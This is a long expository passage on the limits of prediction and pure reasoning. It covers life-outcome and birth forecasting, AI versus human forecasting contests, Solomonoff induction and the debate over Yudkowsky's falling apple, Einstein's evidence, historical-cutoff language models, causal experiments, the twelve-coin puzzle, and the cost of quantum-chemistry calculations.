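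Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton University (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked into this by interviewing 40 of the families, including many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best algorithm predicted. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

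prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much the outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for such people. The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error. (Grade averages run from 1 to 4.)

| Child | Predicted average | Actual average | What the data had missed |
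|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | For one term he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents helped her into a better one |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her conflict with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest answer, "not very close" |

The surveys available for prediction ended when Charles was nine, years before his term in the basement, so no analysis of them could have revealed it. Learning error was also hard to avoid. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and a program considered only single variables and pairs, the program would have to estimate 500,500 numbers with grades for only 2,121 children.

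A more intelligent forecaster with the same data could reduce only the learning error. To reduce the rest, it would need different data, such as answers to a more detailed question about Hennessey's mother or another survey at age 14. The interviews can't show how much of the error is learning error. They also can't prove what caused each child's grades, because the families explained events years later, when a plausible story is easy to find. Lundberg and colleagues partly guarded against this by having an interviewer who didn't know the child's grades ask most of the questions.

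Researchers have estimated how much of the error in predicting births is due to chance. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some worked from a survey of about 1,400 people and others from government registers covering about 6 million. The score, F1, combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who have a child, and a perfect score is 1.

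To estimate how accurately births could be predicted at best, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance determined births. Chance affected how long a couple took to conceive, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed. They then measured how well a model could predict these simulated births.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
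| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The range in each ceiling reflects uncertainty about how many births result from failed contraception. Births were more common in the survey's sample, which explains some of its advantage, but after correcting for this it still did no worse than the registers. A large language model and another neural network trained on the registers scored 0.57, slightly below an older method. Data on more people wouldn't have helped much either, because the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000. But a single question about whether and when people intended to have children gave a score of 0.64, better than anyone achieved with the registers.

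The real ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one, because the simulation leaves out chance events that change people's minds, such as a breakup or a lost job. Still, better questions might partly close the remaining gap.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Success in music or politics depends on many people who influence one another, and researchers can rarely restart history to see whether the same things would succeed again. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this on a small scale in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site secretly divided the rest at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started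 with the same songs and no downloads.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, ranked 26th among the visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could rank almost anywhere. When the site listed the songs in order of popularity, hits became bigger and even less predictable.

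Different people visited each world, so the worlds weren't completely identical. The experiment therefore shows that small early differences can have large effects, but it doesn't show chaos, because a random process can do the same. For example, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

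Early draws matter most in the urn, whereas small disturbances in a chaotic system matter just as much later on. After a hundred draws from the urn, the final share will typically be within about five percentage points of the current share. If songs spread in a similar way, a record company would learn more from watching a song's first few hundred downloads than from studying it more cleverly before its release.

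### Forecasting contests

Political forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, but how quickly depends on the forecaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In a tournament Tetlock helped run from 2011, the top 2% of participants, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The others must therefore have been much less accurate than was possible. Some slow changes are easier to foresee than others. In a 2023 study of forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders.

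AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares ten professionals with the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer the questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time. The bots trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places. They held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

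Other contests give a similar picture. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot came 37th in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), and AFP reported that they finished first and second. On a different set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That comparison relies on superforecasts from 2024 and a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, disputes the result and argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when it shouldn't.

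The tie on Metaculus could mean that both teams have reached a ceiling, having used nearly all the information available in advance, or that the bots will soon pull ahead. The results would look much the same at first in either case. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could already have a real lead. The contest also measures only the difference between the teams, so they could tie while both were equally far from the ceiling.

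The mathematics of scoring makes a ceiling hard to spot. Suppose the best possible forecast for an event is a probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. A common score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between *q* and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average it comes to

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

These are Lundberg and colleagues' irreducible error and learning error again. If *p* is 70%, the best possible forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21, and someone who always says 60% has one of 0.22. A contest would need about 660 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals answered 99 questions that season.

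There is some evidence for a limit on how accurately people and AI systems can forecast questions that people can already bet on. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters given the current market price with the question. None clearly beat that price, although the superforecasters and one AI system came close. But markets already combine many people's information, so this may only show that market prices are hard to improve on.

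Forecasts of AI progress were clearly less accurate than they could have been. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts expected faster progress and did better, so at least some of the progress may have been foreseeable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example of such underestimates. In the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year.

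Several kinds of data would help to separate a ceiling from a crossing point:

- More seasons with fresh human forecasts. If the bots pull clearly ahead, the professionals had not reached a ceiling. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.
- The same questions asked a week, a month and a year ahead. If better forecasters no longer gain anything over weaker ones at some distance, that suggests a limit there. The Metaculus questions for spring 2026 covered only events up to May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.
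- Worlds that researchers can replay. Alexander describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute that uses the strategy game *Freeciv*. By restarting a saved game many times, researchers can see how often each outcome occurs and compare a forecast with the true odds. They can also change one decision and measure its effect.

*Freeciv* could also test the forecasts that a planner needs most, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

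### Does intelligence matter less for long-term goals?

According to AI Impacts' summary, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that detailed prediction helps with short-term goals, and that doing it as well as possible takes a lot of skill. Long-term outcomes are too unpredictable for this, so even the best planner relies on rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a chief executive with AI advisers for the short-term work might be able to compete with an AI that ran a whole company.

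AI Impacts accepts part of this but disputes the conclusion. It argues that how far ahead someone looks matters less than how chaotic the subject is, and that finding good rules of thumb can itself take great skill. Each extra bit of intelligence brings less benefit in an unpredictable setting. The Swedish data could also mean that chief executives need other qualities, such as charisma, and that people with those qualities are not always the cleverest. AI Impacts concludes that the advantage of a superintelligence may be smaller than people expect, but not close to zero.

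The Swedish data are weak evidence because they show who gets a job, not who would do it best. People may also be poor long-term planners because they get so little practice. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites research in which weather forecasters and chess masters become real experts while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts do not. Weather forecasters do the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, whereas someone with a 20-year plan learns the result once or twice in a career. Sotala argues that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't show that humans are close to them.

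Long-term success also doesn't always require long-term forecasts, since a planner can adjust the plan along the way. If better weekly decisions make a company grow 2% a year while a rival of the same size doesn't grow, the company will be almost 50% larger than the rival after 20 years. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest when someone has to commit to a plan early and can't change it.

### Persuasion without a simulated brain

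AI Impacts also suggests that chaos makes people harder to manipulate. If nobody can predict a brain for more than a moment, a superintelligence couldn't find the most effective message by testing thousands on a simulated person. AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on manipulation may be fairly low. It proposed checking how well humans can brainwash one another, but hadn't done so.

But persuasion doesn't require a simulation of the listener's brain. Language models can shift people's opinions in conversation without one. A persuader can answer objections as they come up, and can use arguments that work on many people without having to predict what any one of them will think. So even if chaos rules out the simulation, that doesn't show that persuasion is tightly limited.

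Shifting opinions on average is still very different from making a chosen person do a chosen thing, which is closer to what AI Impacts had in mind. AI Impacts was also responding to stories in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in disaster. Such a plan would need accurate predictions at every step, and the average success of openly persuasive messages is no evidence that it could work.

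## What can be learned by thought, and what only by experiment?

Children's grades were hard to forecast partly because the forecasters lacked facts, such as Charles's term of online school in the basement. A clever analyst can sometimes infer a missing fact from recorded ones. How much could an analyst infer with unlimited computing power and full use of the data?

### An ideal reasoner

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, described such an analyst in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction treats everything the reasoner has observed as one long string of binary digits. Every computer program that could print such a string counts as a hypothesis about the world. To predict the string, the reasoner follows three steps:

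1. Give every program a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is its length in binary digits. Each extra digit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses start ahead.
2. Whenever a new digit of the string arrives, discard every program that printed something else.
3. Add up the weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1. Predict the digit with more weight behind it.

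A short argument limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a program of length *L* really does generate the string. If a prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong digit, and the reasoner now discards it. The weights add up to no more than 1 at the start, because the programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another. So after *m* mistakes, at most 2^(−*m*) is left. But the reasoner never discards the true program, so at least 2^(−*L*) is left. Therefore

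*m* ≤ *L*

The reasoner makes at most *L* mistakes, however long the string. Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for worlds that involve chance. If we square the gap between the reasoner's probability for each digit and the true probability, then add up these squares over the whole endless string, the expected total is at most (ln 2 / 2) × *L*, or about 0.35 × *L*.

These bounds are a good reason to think that a little data can teach a lot. A program of 1,000 characters is 8,000 binary digits long. One uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 dots and 24 digits per dot, has about 7.4 million. If the program generated the frame, the ideal reasoner would get all but 8,000 of those digits right at worst. (A real scene would need a longer program, which describes the objects, the lighting and the camera as well as the laws of physics.)

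But the bounds cover only the string itself. Two programs may print identical frames of an apple but give different orbits for Mercury. If the reasoner never sees Mercury, the ratio between the programs' weights stays where their lengths first set it, and the reasoner can favour the wrong program forever without making any mistakes as a result.

The bounds also do not apply to any method that a real computer could run. To carry out the procedure exactly, the reasoner would have to know whether each program will ever print another digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out in every case. Trying all the programs of just 300 digits would mean running about 10^90 of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A good cipher with a 256-digit key produces an endless stream of digits from a short program. The ideal reasoner would soon predict the stream,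 but no known practical method does better than guessing.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagined this ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple. He wrote that by the third frame a superintelligence would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though Newton's mechanics might still rank higher. He added that it might even guess the theory from one frame, if the frame showed how a blade of grass bends. Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames, because two give only a speed. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple drops about 1.1 cm further between the second and third frames than between the first and second.

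In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed this, reading the passage as a claim that the frames would make Newton's gravity very probable and relativity fairly probable. Simpler theories explain the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might speed up downwards by nature. A reasoner who explains the fall by attraction between masses has to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. Two apples dropped together seem to count against universal attraction, since they fall without approaching each other.

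The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes them billions of times harder. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) When Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in 1798, he had to hang small lead balls from a wire near much heavier ones and shield them from draughts. Telling relativity from Newton's theory is even harder. Over those three frames, their predictions differ by roughly a billionth of the 1.1 cm, which is a tenth of the width of an atom.

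titotal had illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and near the end revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither theory of gravity, so no amount of thought could have found one there.

Defenders of the passage reply that titotal measures simplicity in the wrong way. Solomonoff's weights depend on how briefly one can state a theory, and a theory can be short to state but hard to calculate with. Einstein's equation is short for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. Besides the fall, a real photograph shows shadows, colours and refraction in drops of water, which carry information about light, and Einstein's own route to relativity began with light. The picture also comes from a world where apples grow and somebody builds cameras, which most simple laws of physics would not allow.

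These replies add candidates but not much data. An ordinary camera records only three colour intensities at each pixel, and nobody can recover a full spectrum from three numbers. Suppose that relativity takes 100 more binary digits to state than a constant downward acceleration. It then starts with about 10^−30 times as much weight, and frames that fit both theories equally well don't change that ratio. (Nobody knows the real difference in length, which also depends on the programming language.) Yudkowsky's sentence may be literally true if a hypothesis with any weight above zero counts as "under consideration". But in that sense relativity was under consideration before the first frame, so seeing the apple contributed almost nothing.

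Yudkowsky's story is more realistic about data than his apple example. The first picture from the stars contains 4,194,304 binary digits. After a whole civilisation has studied it for ten years, two rival theories remain, and the scientists need a second picture to eliminate one. The third picture requires a major change to the equations. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show some students only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. None of titotal's objections applies to the story's wider claim, that people leave most of the information in their data unused. titotal even agrees that an AI with the same experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did.

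### Einstein's evidence

Einstein is the usual example of a scientist whose reasoning went beyond the available evidence. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the data were too scarce for anyone to have reached general relativity by generalising from examples. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and that the way large language models are built prevents them from doing this.

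Einstein's data were few, but each fact ruled out a great many theories:

- Objects of different materials fall at the same rate. By 1889 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in twenty million.
- Light travels at the same speed for every observer, and nothing can outrun it. Einstein had built this into special relativity in 1905, drawing on equations that summed up decades of experiments with electricity and magnetism. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, so the two conflicted.
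- Newton's law predicts the motions of the planets very well, so a new theory had to agree with it almost everywhere.
- Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and it turns 43 arcseconds per century further than Newton's law can explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Astronomers had known of a discrepancy since 1859.

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall feels no weight, and made this the starting point for a theory in which gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. The story supports Yudkowsky to the extent that the facts about falling were already common knowledge and only Einstein saw what could follow from them.

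But thought had earlier led Einstein to a wrong theory, which he published with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1913. The following March he wrote to his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted it, whether or not the coming eclipse observations succeeded. The theory predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn by only 18 extra arcseconds per century, too few to match observations. This mismatch was one of his reasons for giving the theory up in 1915, and he soon found that his new equations gave the correct figure of 43.

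General relativity had a rival, proposed by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström in 1913. His theory was mathematically simpler, and it was consistent with special relativity and with the fact that all objects fall at the same rate. Under his theory, Mercury's orbit should turn slightly in the direction opposite to the observed one, and the Sun should not bend starlight. Nothing in the logic of either theory shows which one describes the real world.

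The eclipse of May 1919 let astronomers photograph stars close to the Sun and measure how far their light had bent. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds, while Newton's predicted half that if light consists of particles that fall like anything else. The best photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98, which was about six standard errors from Newton's value and little more than one from Einstein's. A few photographs from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to Newton's value, but the astronomers discounted this result because the images were out of focus. When others remeasured those images in 1979, they got about 1.55.

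Mercury's orbit had given Einstein good grounds for confidence, but he had known in advance the number his theory had to match. The 1919 eclipse tested a prediction about something nobody had yet measured, and it ruled out Nordström's theory. Einstein's certainty couldn't have replaced that test, because in 1914 he had been equally certain of his 1913 theory, which gave the Newtonian value for the bending of starlight. A German expedition travelled to the Crimea in 1914 to photograph an eclipse, but the outbreak of war stopped it. Good photographs would probably have shown Einstein that he was wrong.

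### Language models trained on old books

Several groups are now trying to repeat this episode with AI. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a language model trained only on what people knew by 1911 could discover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes the first attempts.

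Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to Einstein's 1905 proposal of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers just imitated the style of old physics books.

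This failure is weak evidence about what a more capable reasoner could do with the same library. *GPT-1905*, a version of Hla's model with a later cutoff, has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, which was the largest historical model its developers knew of. All these models are tiny by current standards, and too little text from before 1911 may survive to train a large model in the usual way.

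It is also hard to keep later knowledge out. Old texts often have the wrong dates, and scanned collections mix in newer material. Nick Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that its 1913 model needed about 30% more bits per byte to predict text from after its cutoff than text from before it, as expected if most of the later text was new to it. But this average can't rule out a few leaked pages, and a single page about relativity could spoil the test. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version, in which a committee picks a past breakthrough that the AI's developers don't know about and supplies a carefully filtered record of everything known before it.

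Invented worlds avoid the problem of leaks, because nobody has written about their laws. ARIA, a British government research agency, has taken this approach in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) to test whether AI systems can infer new rules when they have plenty of computing time. In an earlier test that Zhang describes, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on the simulated orbits of many planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model did learn from the data, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. The data were sufficient this time, since Newton had found the law from less, so the model's reasoning was at fault.

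A success with a 1911 model would be impressive, but Einstein has already shown that someone could think of general relativity from the evidence available by 1915. The test would measure whether a machine can do the same. It could also exaggerate the machine's ability, because the examiners know the right answer. If a model produced a thousand theories and the examiners picked out general relativity, they would be relying on a century of later experiments. Physicists in 1915 had theories from both Einstein and Nordström, and could not use those later experiments to choose between them.

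### Problems that need no outside data

In mathematics, thought is enough, because a proof starts from axioms and each step follows from earlier ones. Anyone who checks the steps knows that the conclusion holds without measuring anything. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for 167 years. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of the infinitely many cases it covers without finding an exception, but an unchecked case could still have been one. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) recounts that on November 20, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof found together with the company's AI, Claude. ifeng's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts the proof's length at about 17 million lines of code, all of which a computer has checked.

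All the information needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis was available in 1859. People had not worked out the consequences of what they already knew, and more intelligence can do that.

Calculations in theoretical physics are similar. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test made by Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and colleagues. They used other physicists' unpublished results, so that no AI could have read the answers. Each problem would take a leading specialist about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of them, and by the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. Raju's team then gave Astra the official solutions to the problems it had missed, and it found mistakes in several. According to Huxiu, its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at a cost of less than three dollars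 per problem.

Theories of quantum gravity would unite Einstein's theory with quantum mechanics, but a machine that could detect the relevant effects is far beyond present technology. Huxiu reports that AI can generate self-consistent theories that nobody can test. A much more intelligent system might find contradictions in most of them, or show that one of them implies something measurable. If several survive, though, physicists will lack the evidence to choose between them, as they would have in choosing between Einstein's and Nordström's theories of gravity without observations of Mercury's orbit or a solar eclipse.

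### When watching can't reveal the cause

Even a perfect record of the right quantities may not contain the answer. Suppose an engineer looks at 100 readings from a pump and notes whether it was vibrating and whether it was hot.

| | Hot | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrating | 40 | 10 |
| Not vibrating | 10 | 40 |

Vibration and heat clearly go together, but three different explanations could each produce the numbers in the table. Vibration might cause heat, with the pump vibrating half the time and hot 80% of the time when it vibrates and 20% when it doesn't. Heat might instead cause vibration, with the pump hot half the time and vibrating 80% of the time when hot and 20% when cool. Or a worn bearing that sometimes seizes might cause both.

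The table is symmetrical, but that isn't why the two directions fit equally well. For any two events, the chance of both is

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

so a model in which A comes first can always be rewritten as one in which B does. A million more readings would make the percentages more precise and leave the engineer with the same three explanations. To tell them apart, the engineer has to interfere with the pump.

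| What the engineer does | If vibration causes heat | If heat causes vibration | If the bearing causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches, and counts how often it is hot while vibrating | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shakes it, and counts how often it is hot | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Heats it, and counts how often it vibrates | 50% | 80% | 50% |

If the engineer shakes the pump on 20 randomly chosen occasions and finds it hot on 16 of them, the result is about 47 times as likely if vibration causes heat as under either of the other explanations. The random choice is important because if the engineer shook the pump only on busy days, when it runs hot anyway, the shaking would appear to cause the heat.

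Observation can sometimes help identify a cause without an experiment. Suppose the engineer also has a record of the weather, and on hot days the pump is hotter but vibrates no more than usual. Then heat probably doesn't cause the vibration, because hot weather heats the pump much as an experimenter would. The worn bearing could still be the cause. A reasoner who knows a lot about pumps might rule that out too, but much of that knowledge comes from people who took pumps apart and changed things. A clever analyst is good at finding such accidental experiments in old data, but it is a matter of luck whether the data contain the right one.

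Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out in 2005 and 2006 how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among *N* measured quantities. They assumed that there are no hidden common causes or causal loops, that opposite effects never cancel out perfectly, and that each experiment yields enough data to show exactly which quantities are related. If each experiment randomises one quantity, *N* − 1 experiments are always enough when there are more than two quantities. If each experiment can randomise any number of quantities at once, about log₂(*N*) + 1 are enough. In the worst case, neither number can be reduced.

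The logarithm comes from a neat way of dividing up the work. With eight quantities:

1. Watch all eight without interfering, to find out which pairs have a direct link. This counts as one experiment.
2. Number the quantities from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111.
3. Run three more experiments. In the first, randomise every quantity whose number has a 1 in the first place, in the second every quantity with a 1 in the second place, and in the third every quantity with a 1 in the third place.
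4. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one place, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one member and leaves the other alone. If the link between them survives in that experiment, the randomised quantity is the cause. If it disappears, the other one is.

| Quantities | Experiments, randomising one at a time | Experiments, randomising many at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
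| 16 | 15 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 11 |

Someone who thinks of this plan can replace about a thousand experiments with 11. But the experimenter must be able to control half of the quantities at once, which is easy with a computer program's settings but often impossible with a patient's organs. In the worst case, ten experiments are not enough, however intelligent their designer is.

### Choosing the next experiment

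The British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general way to compare experiments in 1956. First measure how uncertain the experimenter is. If the possible explanations have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

*H* = *p*₁ × log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ × log₂(1/*p*₂) + …

Uncertainty between two equally likely explanations is 1 bit, and among eight it is 3 bits. An experiment's expected information is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the result. The experimenter calculates this for every available experiment and runs the one with the most expected information, or the most per unit of cost.

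Suppose the engineer knows that the bearing is sound and considers the other two explanations equally likely. Another reading from the undisturbed pump has an expected information of zero, because every possible reading is equally likely under both explanations. Shaking the pump once gives an expected 0.07 bits or so. By the same measure, the 1919 eclipse was a good test of the three theories of gravity, because they predicted starlight deflections of 1.75, 0.87 and 0 arcseconds, while dropping another apple would have provided almost no information.

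An old puzzle shows how many measurements a good design can save. One of twelve coins is slightly heavier or lighter than the others. The task is to find the odd coin and determine whether it is heavy or light, using only a balance and as few weighings as possible.

Any one of the twelve coins may be heavy or light, so there are 24 possibilities and the uncertainty is log₂(24), or about 4.58 bits. A weighing has three possible results: the left side goes down, the right side goes down, or the two balance. It yields at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, and reaches that maximum only if all three results are equally likely. The table compares the possible first weighings.

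| Coins on each side | Chance that they balance | Expected information, in bits | Possibilities left after the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.82 | 20 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.25 | 16 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.50 | 12 |
| 4 | 33% | 1.58 | 8 |
| 5 | 17% | 1.48 | 10 |
| 6 | 0% | 1.00 | 12 |

Two further weighings have 3 × 3 = 9 possible outcomes, so they can separate at most nine possibilities. Only four coins against four leaves few enough. The full solution, with the coins numbered 1 to 12, is:

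1. Weigh 1, 2, 3 and 4 against 5, 6, 7 and 8.
2. If they balance, the odd coin is among 9 to 12. Weigh 9, 10 and 11 against 1, 2 and 3, which are now known to be normal.
   - If these balance, coin 12 is odd, and weighing it against coin 1 shows whether it is heavy or light.
   - If they don't, the tilt shows whether the odd coin is heavy or light. Weigh 9 against 10. If one of them tilts the same way, it is the odd coin, and if they balance, it is 11.
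3. If coins 1 to 4 were heavier in the first weighing, either one of them is heavy or one of 5 to 8 is light. Weigh 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6.
   - If the side with 1 goes down, either 1 or 2 is heavy or 6 is light. Weigh 1 against 2.
   - If the side with 3 goes down, either 3 or 4 is heavy or 5 is light. Weigh 3 against 4.
   - If they balance, 7 or 8 is light. Weigh 7 against 8.
4. If coins 1 to 4 were lighter, do the same as in step 3 with "heavy" and "light" exchanged.

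Someone who compares the coins in pairs may need seven weighings. Careful thought can reduce that to three, but not to two. Two weighings have only nine possible outcomes, too few to distinguish 24 possibilities, so even a perfect planner would identify the coin and its fault in at most nine of the 24 cases. Two weighings could be enough only if the planner already knew something about the coins. Knowing that counterfeiters always make their coins too light would leave 12 possibilities, which is still too many. If the planner also knew that three particular coins were genuine, nine possibilities would remain and two weighings would be enough.

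The minimum is usually higher than this in real experiments, because their results are noisy. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong one time in ten gives at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, and repeating the measurement is often the only way to make up the difference.

The savings also depend on having listed the right possibilities. Suppose that coins 1 and 5 are both heavy by the same small amount, although the puzzle assumes that only one coin is odd. The first weighing balances, since there is one heavy coin on each side. In the second, coins 1, 2 and 3 outweigh 9, 10 and 11. In the third, 9 and 10 balance, so the procedure wrongly identifies coin 11 as light. All three results are consistent with that answer. Weighing coin 11 against coin 12 would reveal the mistake, but a planner who trusted the list would see no reason to do it.

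## Why do engineers and drug developers still have to test?

The plan for the coin puzzle fails when two coins are odd, because the planner never listed that possibility. People who design wings, chips or drugs on computers run the same risk. Computed designs fail mainly because nobody has measured a parameter that matters, an accurate calculation would take too much computing, or the model leaves out an interaction. More thought helps a great deal with some of these failures and hardly at all with others.

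### What the calculation leaves out

A silicon crystal conducts electricity roughly a million times better if one atom in a million is phosphorus. Physicists can calculate the properties of pure silicon, or of silicon with a given amount of phosphorus, but they can't calculate how much phosphorus is in a particular block, so someone has to measure it. A clever designer may work out which parameters are worth measuring, or infer one from old records of how the block behaved, but reasoning alone can't determine a parameter if no record depends on it.

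Sometimes the designer knows everything relevant and still can't do the calculation. In principle, an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926 determines almost every property of a material or molecule. But each electron repels all the others, so a program has to track every combination of their positions. If it divides each direction in space into just ten points, one electron takes 10^3 numbers, two take 10^6, and *N* take 10^(3*N*). An aspirin molecule has 94 electrons and would need 10^282 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

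Physicists therefore use approximations. One fast method treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform cloud. For silicon, it gives a band gap (the energy an electron needs to break loose and carry current) of about half the measured value. A more accurate method, called GW, often comes within a few per cent, but in 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues found that even a refined version was off by about a tenth for zinc oxide. GW is also slow. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a calculation that takes an hour for 100 electrons would take more than a year for 1,000 and about 11,000 years for 10,000.

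More thought can lead to better approximations, as it has many times, but probably not to one that is both fast and exact for every material. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a perfect version of the most popular fast method would solve problems that computer scientists believe are too hard even for quantum computers. That proof concerns the hardest cases, though, and engineers can often choose a material that is easy to calculate. Rough calculations are useful too. A company with 10,000 candidate materials can use a method with 20% errors to rule out most of them before anybody makes a sample.

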